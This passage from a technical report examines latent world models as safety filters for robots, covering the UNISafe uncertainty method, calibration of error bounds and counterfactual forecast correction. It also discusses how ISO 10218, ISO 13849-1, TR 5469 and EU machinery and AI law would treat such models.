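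The first test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. Out of 250 starting states from which a crash was avoidable, the filter working from images kept the car safe in 240, and a filter with access to the true state kept it safe in 246. In another simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced violations from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one unsafe episode, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

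In the hardware test, a Franka arm picked up an open bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which candy spilled. A deliberately poor policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one piece fell out. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled a single piece in 15 trials with or without it.

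The same filter still worked with different-colored Skittles bags and a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills with Classic and Peanut M&M's, whose bags were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the pretrained encoder recognized the new bags as similar objects, while the predictor had not learned how they move. They state that their implementation has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

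### Treating unfamiliar transitions as unsafe

A filter of this kind can rate a dangerous action as safe because the model was not trained on its consequences. In an example with the simulated car from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the training data contained no recordings of the car entering a forbidden area. When the researchers rolled the model forward along a path into that area, the model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. The value function learns from such rollouts, so it can give a high value to an action that leads straight into the area.

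Their successor, UNISafe, trains several additional predictors on the same recordings. Each one outputs a bell curve for the next latent state. Wide curves in the same place mean that the outcome is noisy, whereas curves in different places mean that the recordings did not determine the prediction. UNISafe measures the disagreement between the curves as the entropy of all the curves combined minus their average entropy, which is zero when they coincide. When disagreement exceeds a threshold, UNISafe treats the transition as a failure, even if the classifier rates the predicted state as safe. The value function then learns to avoid unfamiliar transitions in advance.

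Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction. For each held-out trajectory, they take a high quantile of the disagreement over its steps, then rank these values across trajectories as in the earlier example. This limits false alarms on familiar trajectories but does not guarantee that the filter will detect any given share of unfamiliar ones, because the calibration set contains none.

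In the simulation used to test UNISafe, a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and the top block has to stay on the bottom one. The training set had 3,000 trajectories, and each filter was tested from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failure | Safe success | Neither | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 30% | 68% | 1% | 7% |
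| UNISafe | 20% | 72% | 8% | 38% |
| Variance between predictions | 18% | 54% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the original filter, but it overrode five times as many actions. The last row shows a simpler version that measures only the variance of the ensemble's average predictions. It had slightly fewer failures, but this was mostly offset by more unfinished tasks.

In a version of the car task whose training data included no failures, UNISafe recognized 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold, but only 43% with the threshold raised by 0.3. A variant that estimated how common the predicted latent state was in the training data, without considering the action that led to it, recognized only 56%, because a wrong prediction can look like an ordinary latent state, as when the model predicted that the car would jump to safety.

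On a real Franka arm, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded movements that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with the original filter. The researchers do not claim system-level safety, because the conformal guarantee covers only the detection of unfamiliar transitions.

Disagreement among predictors can stay low even when all of them are wrong. If heavy and light pucks look the same, every predictor learns the average response to a push, which is wrong for any particular puck, and represents the effect of mass as noise. UNISafe's disagreement measure excludes noise by design, so it misses this error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their filter uses the expected outcome and doesn't account for this kind of uncertainty.

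### How planning selects the model's errors

As You et al. argue, a planner tends to choose plans that the model wrongly rates as good. An error bound that holds for recorded actions may therefore fail for planned ones, even if the robot, the objects and the room stay the same.

Suppose the planner compares 100 pushes, all of which would leave a puck 10 centimetres from its target. The predicted distances have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. For a push picked at random, the error stays within about 2 centimetres 95% of the time. But the planner picks the push with the lowest predicted distance, so the puck ends up on average 2.5 centimetres farther from the target than predicted. The error for the chosen push exceeds the 2-centimetre bound about 90% of the time.

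Real planners should usually do better than this, because similar pushes have similar errors and some pushes really are better than others. They can do worse if the search reaches actions unlike any in the recordings, where the forecast can be wrong by much more than 2 centimetres. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls rollouts that stay coherent but are causally wrong "counterfactual hallucination", and notes that the risk is greatest for actions far from the training data. Training a safety filter involves the same kind of search, since the value function takes the maximum over all actions.

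One remedy is to calibrate on the planner's own choices. The developer fixes the planner, including its safety margin, runs it from 199 randomly chosen starts, and records the error of each plan it executes. In the example with 100 pushes, the 95% bound would grow from about 2 centimetres to about 3.3. If the planner then uses the larger bound as its margin, it will choose different pushes, so the developer has to run new trials. The trials execute plans whose reliability is still unknown, so they should be run in simulation or with low force and speed. Nath and colleagues calibrated on expert rollouts, and Seo and colleagues on held-out data from the training distribution, so neither study tests this remedy.

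A planner can also avoid unfamiliar situations, and the evidence that this helps is better but mixed. In the block-pulling task, penalizing disagreement reduced failures from 30% to 20%. Two standard methods that learn cautious value estimates without measuring uncertainty failed 33% and 41% of the time, so caution alone was not enough. In *Pixels to Proofs*, restricting a planner without a tube to the familiar region reduced violations from 75% to 69% on the cube task but increased them from 22% to 31% on the rope. With about 36 trials each, neither difference is reliable. A familiar latent state may also not be enough protection if the planner takes a new action there.

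A third remedy is to recalibrate while the robot works. After each trajectory, the software might raise the bound by 0.95 millimetres if the error exceeded it and lower it by 0.05 millimetres otherwise. These changes balance only when the bound fails 5% of the time, so the failure rate approaches 5% over time, as long as the errors remain limited. This works without exchangeability, but the bound rises only after it fails. If wear means the bound must be 10 millimetres larger, it has to fail at least 11 times before it catches up. Neither Nath and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues tried online recalibration, so their results are no evidence of how well it would work with a latent planner.

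### Using the error in a forecast

After each action, a robot can compare the world model's forecast with what the camera records. Latent rollout consistency makes the same comparison on stored episodes. At run time, a single error above a 95% bound is weak evidence of a problem, because about one trajectory in 20 should exceed the bound anyway. If errors were independent, three trajectories in a row would exceed it only about once in 8,000 times, so such a run is a good reason to stop the robot and check for a changed object or a worn part.

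The error also contains information about the current situation that may help predict the results of other actions. Suppose a model predicts that a gentle push will move a puck 10 centimetres and a hard push 15. The robot tries the gentle push and the puck moves only 8 centimetres, perhaps because the table tilts slightly. An ordinary world model still predicts 15 centimetres for a hard push from the same start. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) criticizes driving models for similarly predicting the result of an alternative action without using what happened after the original one.

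*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes carrying the error over:

ẑ(a′) = z_{t+1} + μ(z_t, a′) − μ(z_t, a)

Here z_{t+1} is the observed outcome of action a, and μ is the model's prediction for each action. For the hard push, this gives 8 + 15 − 10 = 13 centimetres. The method needs no retraining, and control engineers have long used similar corrections.

Ordinary recordings can't establish that this rule is right, because they never contain the outcomes of two actions under the same disturbance. Suppose the outcome under action a is a number U drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Under a′, the outcome might always be U, or it might always be 1 − U. Both possibilities produce the same distribution of recorded outcomes. But if the robot observes 0.9 after action a, the outcome under a′ would have been 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Predicting every recorded distribution perfectly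 therefore isn't enough to determine which case is true.

The paper's argument for the rule is that actions and disturbances often act as separate forces, whose effects simply add up over a short time. Consider a boat at position x with motor speed u, in a current whose strength depends on position:

dx/dt = u + εx

where ε describes the unknown current. After a short time h, the position is approximately

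x + h(u + εx) + ½h²ε(u + εx).

The motor and the current contribute separately to the term with h, and their first joint effect is ½h²εu. If the boat is 10 metres from the point where the current is zero and the alternative motor speed is 1 metre per second higher, the rule misses about 0.5% of the current's effect after a tenth of a second. Halving the time roughly halves that percentage. *Counterfactual World Models* proves more generally that the squared error, as a share of the variance caused by the disturbance, shrinks with h², and that no method using the same information can have a better worst-case rate.

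On four simulated systems, the correction raised the R² for predicting the outcomes of alternative actions from 38–46% to 86–96%. The researchers also used the correction to search for an action that would have reached the goal under the disturbance that had just occurred. The search succeeded in 35–69% of cases, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but ignored the observed outcome.

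The rule can fail when a disturbance scales the action instead of adding to it. If the gentle push fell short because a worn motor delivers only 80% of each command, the hard push would move the puck 12 centimetres, not the 13 the rule predicts. In two simulated tasks with purely scaling faults, the correction had about twice the squared error of ignoring the observed outcome. Recordings can reveal some large faults of this kind, but confirming that the action and the disturbance are separate requires a simulator or repeated trials under the same disturbance, such as several different pushes on the same tilted table.

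Contact is another exception, because forces change abruptly when objects touch. The correction also increased the error in the predicted velocities of a block that a robot pushed. If a robot's finger just misses a puck on its first attempt, the forecast error is large but contains almost no information about the puck's mass or drag. Adding that error to the forecast for a push that does hit the puck would make the forecast worse.

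## What robot safety rules require, and how builders avoid relying on the model

A manufacturer that uses a latent world model to protect people gives it a safety function. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines this as a function that serves to eliminate or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A filter that uses the model to stop the robot's finger before it hits somebody's hand performs a safety function, but a planner that uses the same model to push a puck onto a mark does not. Safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail.

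### The permitted failure rate

ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots, and its current edition dates from February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete application. Part 1 excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

Part 2 lists the safety functions of a robot application and gives each a default performance level, as Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Designers may choose a different level after a more thorough risk assessment. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, defines the levels and sets a range of dangerous failures per hour for each. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to protect anyone.

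| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Default for | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 3 to 10 | Most functions of very weak robots | 300,000 |
| c | 1 to 3 | Emergency stop | 1 million |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | Protective stop, reduced speed | 3 million |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | – | 30 million |

A protective stop is the automatic stop that a light curtain or scanner triggers when somebody comes too close. A learned filter that protects people would do a similar job, so level d is the natural comparison.

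The last column shows how long a test without a single dangerous failure would have to last to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below the level's upper limit. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For level d, that is 3 million hours, or 342 years for one robot. A hundred robots working day and night would need 3.4 years, and a single dangerous failure would raise the total to 4.7 million hours. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* mentions a stricter limit of 0.443 failures per million hours for one way of complying, which would take 6.8 million hours to demonstrate.

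The available evidence falls far short of this. *WorldOracle*, the replay benchmark, contains almost ten hours of recordings. Even if a model made no dangerous errors in ten hours, the test would show only that it makes fewer than 0.3 such errors per hour, and 0.3 is 300,000 times the limit for level d. Conformal prediction would not shorten the test, because with half-second plans, a bound that may fail only once in a million hours needs at least a million hours of calibration data. A simulator could easily generate that much, but that data would test the model only against simulated friction and contact.

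Engineers calculate the failure rates in ISO 13849-1 from component data instead of testing a protective stop for 342 years. These rates mainly concern random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. For software, safety standards rely on the development process, in which engineers write down each requirement and trace it through the design to a test.

That process is hard to apply to a latent model. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains that training data take the place of a written specification in machine learning. Nobody writes a requirement that a puck with twice the drag must glide half as far, so an assessor has no such requirement to trace. The manufacturer has to rely on testing instead, but even 3 million hours without a failure would apply only to similar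 conditions. A network's errors recur whenever the robot meets the same inputs, unlike the random failures of a worn relay. A warehouse full of plastic bags may present those inputs much more often than one full of cardboard boxes.

### European law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It has special rules for safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and for machines with such systems built in. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which brings together the Commission and national authorities, confirms that manufacturers of these products must involve a notified body, an independent organization that assesses conformity.

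The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a latent model whose weights stay fixed after training. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* favors a broad reading, under which a fixed model may count if training has taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. That reading would include almost any useful neural network, and Intertek, as a certification company, has a commercial interest in the answer. The more natural reading is that the term means behavior that changes during use. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, but its editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

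Even on the narrow reading, a manufacturer may need assessment by a notified body. A separate list in the Regulation covers logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. Manufacturers can certify these products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. (Harmonised standards are those the EU has officially cited, so following them creates a presumption of compliance.) EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised machinery standard for AI exists yet. A frozen latent model inside one of these products would therefore still need outside assessment.

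The EU's AI Act would originally have applied to such systems as well. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, exempted machinery from most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on risk management, data quality and accuracy, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI are available, manufacturers may rely on the standards adopted under the AI Act.

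The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under its introductory text, a system intended only for automation or performance optimization has no safety function, which seems to exempt a latent planner. But the legal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A planner that could swing a heavy load into a person might therefore be a safety component, unless other safeguards make its failures harmless.

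### Keeping the model outside the safety function

Engineers usually let the learned model choose movements and use separate, conventional equipment to limit those movements. TR 5469 provides a scheme for this, sorting AI technology by whether known methods can make it safe enough, and its uses by their influence on safety. For technology in the worst class, which may include deep networks, the report identifies no adequate methods if the AI can influence a safety function, even indirectly. If the AI is separated well enough to have no influence, existing standards suffice for the safety function, whichever network plans the movements.

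Speed and separation monitoring works this way. A scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller stops the robot if the distance becomes too short. In simplified form, the minimum distance is

S = v_h·(t_r + t_s) + v_r·t_r + b + margin,

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time and b the braking distance. Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves toward the person at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop. In that time, the person covers 64 centimetres and the robot 25, so the minimum is 89 centimetres plus a margin for measurement error and outstretched arms. Engineers can measure every value for the robot, and they assume a high speed for the person. The latent model's forecast does not enter the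 calculation.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild. ISO 10218-2 limits the force and pressure of that contact, and distinguishes between a body part that the robot clamps and one that can move away. These limits also apply whatever the model predicts.

The planner must be unable to redraw the scanner's zones or raise the speed limit, because otherwise it would become part of the safety function. A planner can also affect the safety system indirectly by triggering it more often, and TR 5469 assigns this case to a stricter category than full separation. A manufacturer should therefore design the protective stop to work even if the planner constantly steers the robot toward people.

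### Hazards that stopping does not remove

Conventional safeguards control the robot's own motion much better than they control the objects it handles.

| Hazard | Conventional protection | What still has to be predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Arm hits or clamps a person | Distance monitoring, force limits, stop | Very little |
| Held knife cuts a person | Distance monitoring, fence | Whether the held object is sharp, if people may come close |
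| Object slips from the gripper | Load limit, gripper that stays closed without power | Weight and friction |
| Liquid spills | Lid, gentle acceleration | Fill level and viscosity |
| Object breaks | Low gripping force | Strength of the object |
| Pushed object leaves the table | Raised edge | Drag and release speed |

A protective stop can even cause a spill. Braking from 1 metre per second in 0.3 seconds, as in the example above, is a deceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared, at which the surface of a liquid settles at an angle of about 19 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the liquid rises about 1.4 centimetres at the front, and sloshing can take it higher. A stop also comes too late for the puck once the finger has released it. Force limits don't protect fragile objects either, because a force that is harmless to a hand can crush an egg.

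European law nevertheless covers some of these hazards. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems that prevent a piece held by the machine from falling or being ejected. IBF Solutions notes that ISO 10218 also includes a normal stop, used for example at the end of a shift, which should not release the load unintentionally. Neither rule specifies how hard a robot should grip an unfamiliar box. If the state of the art doesn't allow manufacturers to meet an objective of the Regulation fully, they have to come as close as possible.

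Preventing drops and spills is a plausible first use for learned filters. A dropped cup usually injures nobody, so the risk assessment may accept a much higher failure rate than performance level d allows. A filter like the one that reduced candy spills would be useful in a kitchen, as long as nobody relied on it to protect a child from hot oil.

### Evidence that is still missing

The rules contain no accepted measure of latent accuracy. The AI Act's accuracy requirement, which the Commission must carry over, obliges developers to declare their metrics but does not prescribe one for world models. A manufacturer could declare a probe's R² or latent rollout consistency, but both can be high even when the model is wrong about the moment of contact. TR 5469 warns that accuracy metrics are generally not enough to establish safety, and that reducing performance to one number can hide safety problems.

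A useful tolerance would be based on the hazard. Suppose a planner aims to stop a puck after 20 centimetres, and the table ends after 25. If the model estimates the drag as γ̂ and the true value is γ, the planner releases the puck at 20·γ̂ centimetres per second and the puck glides 20·γ̂/γ centimetres. It falls off the table if the model overestimates drag by more than 25%, whereas an underestimate only makes it stop short. The safety tolerance therefore needs to limit only overestimates, but R² penalizes errors in both directions. TR 5469 partly follows this hazard-based approach by recommending test data for every identified hazard, with all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it, but it sets no tolerances for physical quantities.

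Builders also lack ground truth outside the laboratory. For self-evolving systems, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable recording of safety-related decisions and to keep the data for a year. Those logs could record that a filter allowed a push, but not the box's friction. A robot could weigh some objects with a wrist force sensor or make a gentle test push, but these measurements would cover only some of the quantities that a simulator provides.

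Test hours from one version of a model are weak evidence about the next, because retraining can change any of the model's predictions. TR 5469 notes that data added to reduce one risk may affect how the model handles others. Repeating the 3-million-hour test on the new version within a month would take about 4,100 robots running continuously. Developers could instead run the new model alongside the old one without giving it control, but this would test its forecasts only for movements that the old planner chose.

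The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that affects safety, and that requires certain additional protective measures. Planned retraining falls outside this definition, so the definition does not determine how much testing each new version needs.

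ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, may fill some of these gaps. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions around AI. Part 3 will give examples. The comment period for its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

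*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious approach, in which an AI system comes with a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The paper ranks world models by how much assurance each provides. Latent world models are roughly trained black-box simulators, which rank near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, as do models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws, meaning they include everything those laws allow to happen.

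A sound model addresses the main weakness of proofs about learned models, but it can make a robot too cautious to be useful. The drag of the simulated pucks ranged from 0.5 to 4 per second, so a sound model that cannot tell them apart has to allow for the whole range. To keep every puck within 25 centimetres, the planner would have to limit the release speed to 12.5 centimetres per second. A puck with the highest drag would then stop after about 3 centimetres, far short of a mark at 20 centimetres. A learned estimate of each puck's drag would permit faster pushes, but the proof would then depend on the accuracy of that estimate.
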